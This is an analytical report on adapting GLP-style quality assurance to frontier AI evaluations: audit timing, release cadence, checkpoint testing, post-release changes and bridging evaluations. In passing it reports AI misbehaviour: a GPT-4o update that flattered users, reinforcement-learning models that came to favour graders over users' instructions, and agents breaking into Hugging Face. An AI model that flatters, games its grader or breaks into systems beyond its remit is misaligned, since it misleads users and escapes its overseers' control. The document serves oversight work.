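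The right-hand column has to follow the evaluation, but it may still overlap with other release work. Suppose that auditing what is left takes a days, corrections take c days and signatures take s days. Suppose also that the release would have waited another w days anyway, perhaps for engineers to finish testing a safety filter. Then:

added delay = a + c + s − w, or zero if w is larger

In a hypothetical example, the audit takes two days, corrections take one day and signatures take half a day. If the filter needs two more days, the added delay is a day and a half. If the filter needs a week, there is no added delay. The formula assumes that the other work does not depend on the audited result. If managers need the result to decide what kind of filter to build, the engineers cannot start early and w is close to zero.

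The developer can shorten the delay by starting the audit early. If evaluators run 300 questions evenly over five days, auditors can check each day's transcripts on the following day and have only 60 left when the evaluation ends. They can also divide the work, so that three people do the 15 hours of tracing in five hours.

Queues for auditors are a bigger danger than the length of any one audit. Evaluations of a new model tend to finish together because they all start from the same near-final version. If ten pivotal evaluations finish on the same day and each still needs eight hours of checking, two auditors will need a full working week, while five will need two days. A developer that sizes its quality assurance unit for the average week will therefore face long delays when it wants to release a model. It could borrow trained staff from other teams for those weeks, provided they had no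 part in the evaluations they check.

Collecting signatures can also take longer than necessary. *Implementing OECD GLP principles for the evaluation of novel vector control tools* describes a GLP study of mosquito nets in which the study director signed the final report, and then the quality assurance manager, the facility's management and the sponsor countersigned it. FDA's rule requires only the study director's signature on the report and the quality assurance unit's on its statement. Each extra signature can add delay, because the signer may be away when the report is ready.

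### Deciding before the final report

FDA dealt with the "several months" by letting companies apply to start a first trial in people before most of the audit is done. Since 1995 it has accepted applications with a summary based on unaudited draft reports. The people who judged the proposed trial reasonably safe sign the summary to attest that it accurately reflects the animal data. The final reports come later and must begin by listing any changes from the summary or stating that there are none. In the meantime, the company must report to FDA anything it finds that could affect the safety of the people in the trial.

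FDA's *Content and Format of INDs for Phase 1 Studies of Drugs* (2000) clarified that the company has 120 days from the date FDA receives the summary to submit the final, quality-assured report. FDA considered that enough time to complete the report, and assumed that most trials would start soon after its initial 30-day review. Volunteers could therefore be taking the drug for about 90 days before the final report was due. FDA still lists the 2000 document as final guidance in its *Phase 1 IND Guidance Documents*.

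FDA justified the change by saying that, as far as it knew, the audit rarely altered findings in ways that mattered for deciding whether a drug was safe to try in people. This is limited evidence, because most companies had been sending in only final reports, so FDA would have seen few of the drafts. It planned to compare early and final reports after two or three years, but its 2000 document gives no results. The drafts also came from laboratories that already worked under GLP, with approved protocols and inspections during the study. The first drafts from an AI developer new to these practices could well change more.

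The consequences of an error in the draft also differ. A first trial in people has medical monitoring and rules for stopping. A developer that gives a model to a small group of testers has a similar safeguard because it can withdraw access, so it could reasonably proceed on an unaudited draft with a date set for the final report. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it should wait for the audit.

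Vahle and colleagues suggest a compromise for companies that ask regulators to let them skip the two-year cancer study. They think a draft report of the six-month rat study should usually be enough if it contains final audited data and a signed pathology report. For AI, that would mean auditing the scores before the decision and leaving the rest of the report until later. Most of the benefit of an audit comes from checking the scores, so this seems a good compromise when time is short.

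### When the audit finds errors

An audit that finds nothing adds only the time it takes to carry out. An audit that finds a serious error can add much more, depending on what the evaluators have to redo. They can correct a miscopied score in the report in minutes. If the grading model misgraded a class of answers, they have to grade those answers again, which may take a day. If they tested the model with the wrong system prompt, they have to repeat the evaluation, which may take hours for an automated test but weeks for a trial with human participants.

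A developer can estimate the average delay from errors by multiplying the chance of each kind of error by the time needed to fix it and adding the results. If one evaluation in ten needs a three-day repeat, the average delay is 0.3 days per evaluation. This average is little help in planning a particular release, because a repeat takes the full three days. With ten such evaluations and independent errors, the chance of at least one repeat is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the developer should leave three days free in the schedule. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, since there are no published error rates for AI evaluations checked in this way.

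The audit is not to blame for all of this delay. Without it, the developer would have released on time with a wrong score, or someone would have found the mistake later, when it was harder to fix. The German Mouse Clinic's misplaced sample list shows that poor records can cause long delays even without an audit. But an audit can waste time on trivial points. The developer should decide in advance which kinds of error stop a release and which can wait for an amendment to the report, because it will be hard to agree on this the night before a launch.

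Inspections during the evaluation are the best protection against having to repeat it late. An inspector who checks the system prompt on the first morning can catch an error that would otherwise surface in the final audit, after the window for testing has closed.

### Building the system

Setting up a quality system takes years in most documented cases. The German Mouse Clinic took two years to adopt ISO 9001, which is more general than GLP, and the World Health Organization's handbook allows 24 months for a laboratory to reach GLP from scratch.

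Begg, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Developing laboratory capacity for Good Laboratory Practice certification*, compared the handbook's timetable with what happened at an insecticide-testing laboratory in Tanzania. They traced 456 activities through to-do lists, meeting minutes and audit reports, and interviewed 20 staff. The process took 47 months. Establishing the quality assurance unit took 17 months instead of the two planned in the handbook, and training staff on the computer systems took 38 months instead of three.

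These figures include long periods when nobody was working on the task, for example between booking a course and attending it. Some of the delay also had local causes, because the laboratory had to improve its buildings and the region had few GLP experts. An AI company in a rich city would avoid many of these problems and would not need to house insects. It would still have to find people who understand both auditing and AI evaluation, which could be at least as hard as finding GLP experts in East Africa. Begg and colleagues also found that the inspectors' checklist did not cover computer systems well enough, which would matter more for AI evaluations because they rely almost entirely on such systems.

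The developer only has to set up GLP once, and doing so need not delay any particular model. While it builds the system, it can keep evaluating and releasing models as before, though without the assurance that GLP provides. It can also start with one kind of evaluation. African laboratories working towards GLP ran practice studies to find out where they fell short, according to *Multi-site comparison of factors influencing progress of African insecticide testing facilities*. An AI developer could practise on a model it has already released, so that a failed audit would not delay a release.

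### How to measure the delay properly

Published evidence on the delay from GLP is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell GLP studies. Charles River's *GLP Toxicology for IND Studies* describes non-GLP studies as "faster, adaptable" and GLP studies as having a "structured timeline", but these descriptions don't measure the delay. Participants at a workshop on treatments for Ebola and related viruses, reported in *Challenges, Progress, and Opportunities*, said only that GLP studies may need more time and effort than basic research. According to a recent FDA flyer, companies that meet only the requirements for an early trial will save six to 12 months, but that figure covers far more than GLP.

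Laboratories could supply much of the missing data from their own archives. A GLP report already gives the dates of the quality assurance inspections and of the study director's signature. If laboratories added the dates when the auditors received the draft, returned their findings and accepted the corrections, readers could separate the time spent on the audit from the time spent on corrections and waiting. Comparing GLP studies with non-GLP studies of the same design from the same laboratory would show how much of the total time the quality system adds.

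An AI developer could learn more from a small experiment over its next few releases. On the day managers received the unaudited report, they would record a provisional decision and the earliest date they could release the model without an audit. After the audit, they would record the final decision and the new date. The difference between the dates would be the delay, and the number of changed decisions would give some idea of whether the delay was worthwhile.

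## Measuring how often models change and how long evaluators get

OpenAI released a new named model every five weeks on average between December 2025 and November 2026. That figure is only a starting point for planning GLP-style assurance, because a model also changes during training and after release. Named releases are easy to count, but outsiders can't see most checkpoints, the versions of a model's weights that a developer saves during training. Deployment-time changes, such as a new system prompt or tool, don't alter the weights and can happen several times a month.

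### Named releases

The table covers OpenAI's general-purpose and coding models. Its last column leaves out the smaller and cheaper versions and counts only the main models.

| Release | Date | Days since last release | Days since last main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 March | 13 | – |
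| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 36 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 22 | 75 |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the list of announcements on its website. The date for GPT-5.2 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and the latest date comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

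The average gap is 34 days between releases and 57 days between main models. On this schedule, a developer would complete its full set of pivotal evaluations about 11 times a year if it ran them for every release, or six or seven times if it ran them only for main models. Whether less testing is safe for the smaller models depends on how much they differ from the models already tested.

OpenAI released models more often in the autumn, but only smaller ones. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, it averaged a release every 19 days, compared with every 44 days before that. Yet it took 75 days to replace the main model, one of the longest gaps in the table. Some of the increase may be due to how the table counts releases, since it lists GPT-5.6 as one release although that model also came in several versions.

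Other choices about what to count affect the averages. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model, and without it the longest gap between main models would be 84 days. GPT-5.3 Instant first appears in OpenAI's notes on 3 March under the heading "update", although its version number is new. The table also leaves out voice and image models, several of which OpenAI announced in the autumn.

A release date often marks only the start of a rollout. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in its work and coding products on 22 September but not in ordinary chat until 7 October. Evaluators could have used those two weeks to keep testing before most people had the model. They had no such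 interval with GPT-6.2, which OpenAI launched in its work product, coding tool and developer interface on the same day.

OpenAI's schedule doesn't describe the whole industry. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, has a release date of 19 May in a table by Epoch AI, in the middle of OpenAI's 77-day gap. One way to measure the pace across companies is by how long each model remains the best. Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee tracked which model led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, he found that GPT-4 led for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks.

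Some of those 17 changes may be measurement noise. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6, with a 90% range from 142.6 to 147.3. OpenAI's o3, which came out 16 days later, scored 147.1, with a range from 145.3 to 148.5. The ranges overlap, so o3 may not have been better. But a company that expects to lead for only seven weeks has a commercial reason to resist any delay, since each week uses up a seventh of that time.

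The same data suggest that consecutive models usually differ less than the frequency of releases implies. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points in the 57 days between OpenAI's main models. That is less than the width of either range above. But small differences add up, and Epoch puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. A composite score could also hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

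### Checkpoints during training

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint. Most checkpoints never leave the company and need no assurance. The important ones are those that evaluators test and the one that the developer releases. These are often different, because waiting for the final weights before starting any tests would delay the release by the full length of the evaluation.

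In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than on the final models. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were basically identical to the models it launched. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how many checkpoints the evaluators tested and how much training followed the last one.

In a hypothetical case, the last stage of training takes eight weeks. Evaluators test checkpoints from weeks two, four and six, and the company releases the one from week eight, so a quarter of this training happens after the last checkpoint they tested. Another developer might test only one checkpoint, saved two days before the end. That test would provide better evidence about the released model but wouldn't show a trend. If a dangerous-capability score rose from 10% to 20% to 30% over the first developer's three checkpoints, that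 developer could at least predict a score of about 40% for the released model.

Behaviour can also change during that last stage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for answers a grader scores highly. As this training progressed, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. A checkpoint from partway through training might therefore look better behaved than the released model. The paper does not give a rate for this change that a developer could apply to its own model.

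The untested gap also makes it harder to check a developer's results afterwards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that repeating a company's evaluation may take a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the procedure, which is often difficult to achieve. A developer that archives each tested checkpoint, as GLP's archive requirement would suggest, at least keeps the model version needed to repeat the evaluation.

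Outsiders may soon be able to report more about checkpoints. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them checkpoints, source code and training data. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will have access to selected models, including some that OpenAI has not released.

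There is also a case for timing tests by capability rather than by date. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing a model when it passes the previous state of the art, even if that happens during training. The faster a model improved during training, the more checkpoints its developer would test.

### Changes after release

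GPT-5.2 changed at least five times in its first two months on sale, or about once every 12 days, according to OpenAI's model notes.

| Date | Change to GPT-5.2 | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Shorter thinking time at two settings, and by mistake at a third | 30 |
| 22 January | New system prompt to make the default personality more conversational | 42 |
| 3 February | Another small cut to the standard thinking time | 54 |
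| 4 February | Correction of the January mistake | 55 |
| 10 February | Update to the style and quality of the Instant version | 61 |

The January mistake affected thinking time, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI meant to shorten it only at the Standard and Light settings but also shortened it at Extended, the setting for users who want more depth, and did not restore it for 25 days. More thinking time generally helps with hard problems, so anyone who evaluated GPT-5.2 at Extended in those weeks tested a weaker system than OpenAI had intended to offer. The equivalent in a toxicology study would be giving the wrong dose for almost a month.

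Some updates change a model's weights but not its name, so a product already on sale gets a new checkpoint. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, without changing the model name users saw. It then changed its router, the software that decides which model answers, to send GPT-5 Instant more of those conversations. For the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI describes the new tone but doesn't say whether it came from new weights or new instructions.

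In late April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update of this sort to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By OpenAI's account, its automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway.

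GLP-style assurance might have put the testers' doubts into a signed report that managers had to read before deciding, but it would not have supplied the missing test. In a smaller case in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve answer length, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Both versions were in use so briefly that an outside evaluation begun on launch day would probably have finished after the withdrawal.

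Changes to the surrounding product are more frequent still. OpenAI's notes for ChatGPT have entries on 14 separate days in October 2026. Several have nothing to do with safety evaluations, such as a new way to pay in Vietnam. But on at least seven of those days, OpenAI changed which model people got, or what it could read or do:

| Date in October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 | Users can upload audio files |
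| 7 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna begin to reach ordinary chat |
| 15 | New voice model |
| 16 | GPT-6 Pro gains better use of tools and several agents working in parallel |
| 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra, which also replaces another model in some default settings |
| 27 | ChatGPT can connect to iCloud email and calendars |
| 28 | ChatGPT's agents can exchange text messages with their users |

These changes clearly differ in importance, but counting days treats them as equal. The last row is part of a series of changes that probably mattered more than some of the named releases. On 29 September, 26 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the model to power "dots", agents that stay on between conversations and have their own cloud computers. A month later the agents could text their users unprompted. On 13 November, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Philippine edition of its release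 notes, they could make purchases if the user approved each one. All of this happened before GPT-6.2 Astra was released on 17 November. An evaluation in early September of a model that answers questions would have given managers little information about an agent that had its own computer and could make purchases.

### How long evaluators get

The evaluation window is the time between evaluators' first access to a near-final model and the decision to release it. It differs from the gap between releases because evaluations can overlap. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days apart, but evaluators could have started on the later model well before the earlier one was released. If each model needs W days of evaluation and a new one arrives every T days, then on average W/T models are under evaluation at once. With OpenAI's gap of 34 days, that average would be about 0.6 models for three-week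 evaluations and 1.4 for seven-week evaluations. A developer can therefore keep up with frequent releases by hiring more evaluators, as long as it starts each evaluation early enough.

The most widely cited evidence that these windows have shrunk is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Citing people familiar with the testing, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Both accounts could be accurate, because automation saves time on question sets but saves little time for expert testers who need weeks to find a model's less obvious abilities. The report is now a year and a half old and covers an earlier generation of models.

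The AI Security Institute's 2024 account is unusually specific about how long careful testing takes. It describes three levels of testing, where worrying results at one level lead to testing at the next. Only some of the other published durations relate to a release.

| Work | Duration | Relation to a release |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's light tests, all automated | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality assurance and reporting | Mainly before |
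| Institute's standard tests, with some expert work | 1–2 weeks | Mainly before |
| Institute's deepest tests, with full expert teams and sometimes trials on people | Several weeks | Mainly before |
| Outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident | Six days on site | None |
| Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI | Four months | Not tied to one model |

The light tests roughly show how much time assurance adds to an AI evaluation, which is otherwise hard to find out. If "a few days" means three to five, then quality assurance, reporting and the rest of the process add between two and 11 days. Any evaluator would have to write a report, so quality assurance alone must add less time than that. The Institute called its levels a work in progress and an "ideal end state", and its staff may be faster or slower now.

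A model that raised concerns at each level would need all three tests. If "several weeks" means at least three, the tests would take more than a month, not counting the final reporting. That fits within the 57 days between OpenAI's main models, but not within a window of a few days. With a window that short, the developer would have to give access earlier or postpone the release when the first results look bad. A developer can extend the window if it decides that the danger justifies it. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the highest level in its safety framework.

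The July investigation followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent two days on site and later returned, for a total of six days. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More days would have helped, as would better-organised records, but GLP addresses only the records.

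Apollo's pilot differs in that its evaluators do not have to wait for a near-final model. Six of them will work inside OpenAI for four months, which at the 2026 pace would cover two main models and three or four releases in all. They will examine training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, together with agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

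More time does not guarantee enough access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it chooses which employees the evaluators may interview. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, takes this to mean that the evaluators are not independent. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more favourable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he also concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so its reports should at least show how much it could do in the four months.

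A developer could make its testing windows comparable by publishing four dates for each pivotal evaluation: when evaluators first had access, when they received the last checkpoint, when they delivered their results, and when managers decided to release. Without these dates, "three weeks of testing" could mean three weeks with a nearly final model, or two weeks with an early checkpoint and a few hurried days with the next one.

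### Changes that outsiders cannot count

A version of OpenAI's model notes from August 2026 has no entries for the launches of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, though it covers later adjustments to both. Since such lists can omit even flagship launches, counts of smaller changes based on them should be read as minimums.

Companies write release notes for customers, so they tend to list changes that customers will notice, such as a new voice, and may omit a slightly stricter safety filter or a revised instruction to the router. OpenAI says it periodically adjusts thinking times based on "ongoing experiments". During such an experiment, two people who choose the same model on the same day may get different systems. Gradual rollouts and automatic replacements have the same effect. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on a newer model.

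Outsiders can try to detect unannounced changes by sending a model the same questions every day. A model's answers vary even when it hasn't changed, so confirming a small change takes a lot of data. Suppose a model refuses 5% of a set of borderline requests and an unannounced update raises this to 7%. A tester would need about 2,200 answers from before the update and another 2,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the tester would not know whether the company had changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

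A developer can track every change to its models, because its engineers have to deploy each one through software that can log it. Before deciding how much assurance is practical, the developer should count the changes logged over the last few months and sort them into new weights, instructions, tools and filters. The total will almost certainly be higher than the number listed in its release notes.

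## Defining the tested model and deciding which changes need new evaluation

To decide which changes need new tests, a developer has to compare the system it now offers with the one its evaluators tested. It can do this only if someone recorded exactly what the evaluators tested. GLP has detailed rules for such a record, because a toxicity result is of little use if nobody knows what substance was tested.

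### How GLP identifies a test article

FDA's *Articles*, a side-by-side comparison of the US and OECD rules, lists duties that continue after a laboratory has analysed a batch of a drug. The laboratory labels each container with a name or code, a batch number and any expiry date. It logs the date and quantity of each batch it hands out, and for studies longer than four weeks it keeps a reserve sample. If technicians mix the drug into feed, they must also check that the mixture is uniform and has the right concentration.

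Some of this work can wait. In its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), FDA accepted that a toxicity test can be valid before anyone knows the drug's precise molecular structure. But it refused to let laboratories wait until after the study to test stability, because testing at the end cannot establish the strength of the doses already given. It also kept the rule that a container stays assigned to one test article for the whole study, because its inspectors had seen laboratories lose track of materials after moving them between containers and destroying the empty ones.

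OECD's *Management, Characterisation and Use of Test Items* (2018) adds a check on arrival, in which the laboratory compares the label with the supplier's certificate before dosing anything. If information about the test article is missing, the study director must declare a deviation from GLP in the final report and describe its effect on the results. OECD lets laboratories define substances with too many constituents to list, such as plant extracts, by their origin and manufacturing process.

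Nobody can read a model's abilities from its billions of weights, so a developer needs to record how it made the model as well as which file it tested. For a line of living cells, OECD suggests recording the passage number, or how many times a laboratory has regrown the cells. The equivalent for a model would be its base model and a list of the training runs it has had since.

### What to record about a model

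The OECD treats a drug mixed with a carrier as a "preparation" and asks for data on both the drug and the mixture. Similarly, users always receive a model's weights with other components, so a record of the tested model has to cover the weights and all of those components.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Fingerprint of the file, base model, training runs since |
| Software that runs the weights | Version, and any compression of the weights |
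| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt |
| Reasoning and sampling | Reasoning effort, randomness setting, attempts per task, length limits |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and what it may access |
| Agent software | Version, how it stores memory, when it stops |
| Safety filters | Versions and thresholds, and whether they were on |
| Router | Which models can answer, and the rules for choosing between them |

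The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical. But fingerprints don't measure how much two files differ. A small correction and two months of training would each produce an entirely new fingerprint, which is another reason to record the training history.

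An engineer with access to the weights can compute the fingerprint before the first run and again after the last, but an outside evaluator using the developer's online service can't. Unless the developer attaches the fingerprint to every answer, the evaluator has to repeat a fixed set of questions during the study, which is a rough equivalent of testing a drug periodically for stability.

The comparison model's version should also be recorded. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for that model's August update, notes that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. A model's name is not enough to identify the version. After the August update, ordinary chat ran a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding and work products kept the July version, and OpenAI distinguishes the two by month.

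The tasks and grading rules belong in the protocol rather than in this record, but evaluators should track changes to them just as carefully. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments), recommends keeping grading identical across models. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find the most a model can do. Evaluators who adjust them should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

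Without such records, even a small discrepancy is hard to explain. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on the day it published them. A spokesperson said that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. That is plausible, but a reader can't tell which of the three explains a particular correction.

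### One model, two scores

The software around a model can change its score by far more than a few points. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports scores from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

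| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter. Engineers who worked only with the Provider Adapter might conclude that reasoning effort isn't worth recording. Recording the whole configuration is therefore safer than recording only the settings that seem important at the time.

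The two figures soon caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but much of the difference in the published comparison came from the change of harness.

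OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its claim that these features matter.

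If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability and a score of 80% triggered stronger safeguards, Astra would have scored well below that threshold with the Standard harness and well above it with the Provider Adapter. Such a large gap is more likely in a hacking task with hundreds of steps, where the model needs to remember earlier work as it does in the games, than in a set of separate virology questions.

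Evaluators should test a dangerous ability with the best software a user could plausibly obtain or build. The usual settings are more informative for questions about everyday behaviour, such as how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August, when it tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort and most safety behaviour at the lowest effort users get.

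### When evaluators tested a different checkpoint

If a developer continues training after evaluators have tested a checkpoint, it can repeat all the pivotal evaluations, run a smaller bridging evaluation, or argue that the new checkpoint is equivalent to the tested one.

| Option | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | Full results from the released checkpoint | Training continues in the meantime, so the new results are also out of date |
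| Bridging evaluation | Results from both checkpoints on tests chosen in advance, and a largest acceptable difference | The tests are too small, or miss the ability that changed |
| Argue equivalence | A log of the training between the checkpoints, and measurements that show they behave alike | The developer judges the training by its purpose instead of its effect |

OpenAI used different approaches for different risks when it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August 2026, four weeks after the first version of Sol. Its safety framework has a "High" threshold for serious risks and a "Critical" threshold for more extreme ones. In biology, OpenAI reran all four tests for the High threshold and two of the three for Critical. On those two, Sol scored far below the thresholds, with 5.3% against 30% for predicting which proteins bind and 12.6% against 90% for designing DNA sequences.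 Both scores were slightly lower than in July.

OpenAI skipped the third Critical test because a majority of the three had to exceed their thresholds, so its result couldn't change the decision. That logic is sound, and skipping the test saved time. But the July version of Sol had scored 0.529 on this test against a threshold of 0.600, much closer than on either of the others, so it was probably the most informative of the three for tracking the trend.

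OpenAI ran its hacking tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" instead of the released models. It argued that it had added no new training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" after those checkpoints. But training designed to improve ordinary programming could also improve hacking. The system card doesn't report how much training followed the checkpoints or any hacking test results from the final models.

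A bridging evaluation could have covered the gap, but some of the available tests would have been unsuitable. Sol's checkpoint already solved 97% of OpenAI's short hacking challenges, so that set could hardly have detected an improvement. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so chance can change the result. In a scenario about evading a firewall, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Some of this variation may be luck. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time, so two such models would get different results about half the time.

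OpenAI ran none of its usual tests for AI self-improvement, the risk that a model could speed up AI research. Instead, it relied on the updated Sol having similar capabilities to the July version "across several intelligence evaluations", which it did not name. Its conclusion may well be right, since only four weeks had passed between the versions. If OpenAI had named the evaluations and set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, they could have served as a bridging evaluation.

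Results can also carry over between two products that use the same weights. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where the extra computing could change the risk. Its August figures for the two Critical biology tests give this approach some support. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% on DNA design, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.5, and both scored below 1% on protein binding.

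*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 post by Parv Mahajan and a colleague, criticises the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, for which they found no public safety results. They became interested in Pro models after accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper version, which cost them $6,000 and gave a noticeably higher score. They later conceded that Pro is probably extra software around the same model, and they thought catastrophic harm highly unlikely, but they still wanted separate results. In support, they noted that OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately in biology, partly because the standard version was already near the High threshold.

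The closer the earlier checkpoint's score was to the threshold, the more precise the bridging evaluation has to be. A ten-point difference between checkpoints could change the decision if the earlier score was five points below the threshold, but it hardly matters if the earlier score was 40 points below.

Precision takes a lot of answers. Suppose both checkpoints would answer a fraction p of the questions correctly, and the developer wants an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of d or more, at the usual 5% level. The number of independent answers it needs from each checkpoint is roughly:

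n = 12.4 × p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 40%, ruling out a rise of ten points takes about 300 answers, while ruling out a rise of three points takes about 3,300. Asking both checkpoints the same questions reduces these numbers somewhat. Finding "no significant difference" on 300 questions does not show that the checkpoints are equivalent, because the test could easily miss a real rise of several points.

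### What existing rules treat as a new model

Developers already have to make some of these decisions under their own policies and new laws. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary company policy. The version described here is from April 2025, and the August 2026 system card links to it. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

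| Text | Changes that trigger action | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A new frontier model, an update with unexpectedly large gains in capability, or a change in deployment that makes an earlier report inapplicable | Evaluate the model and add safeguards if needed |
| EU code | A material change in capabilities, tools, computing or use that undermines the earlier justification for accepting the risk | Update the risk assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
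| SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a report by the time of deployment; large developers include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish a similar report |

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. The state can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow its own framework. The law doesn't require the developer to repeat any particular test. A developer could therefore count few changes as substantial and still comply, although it would have to publish its criteria. A written set of change classes would be a natural way to explain those criteria.

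OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates is somewhat circular, because the company can't know that an update has made a model unexpectedly capable until it tests the updated model. Using the trigger therefore requires a small routine test of each update, which a bridging evaluation provides.

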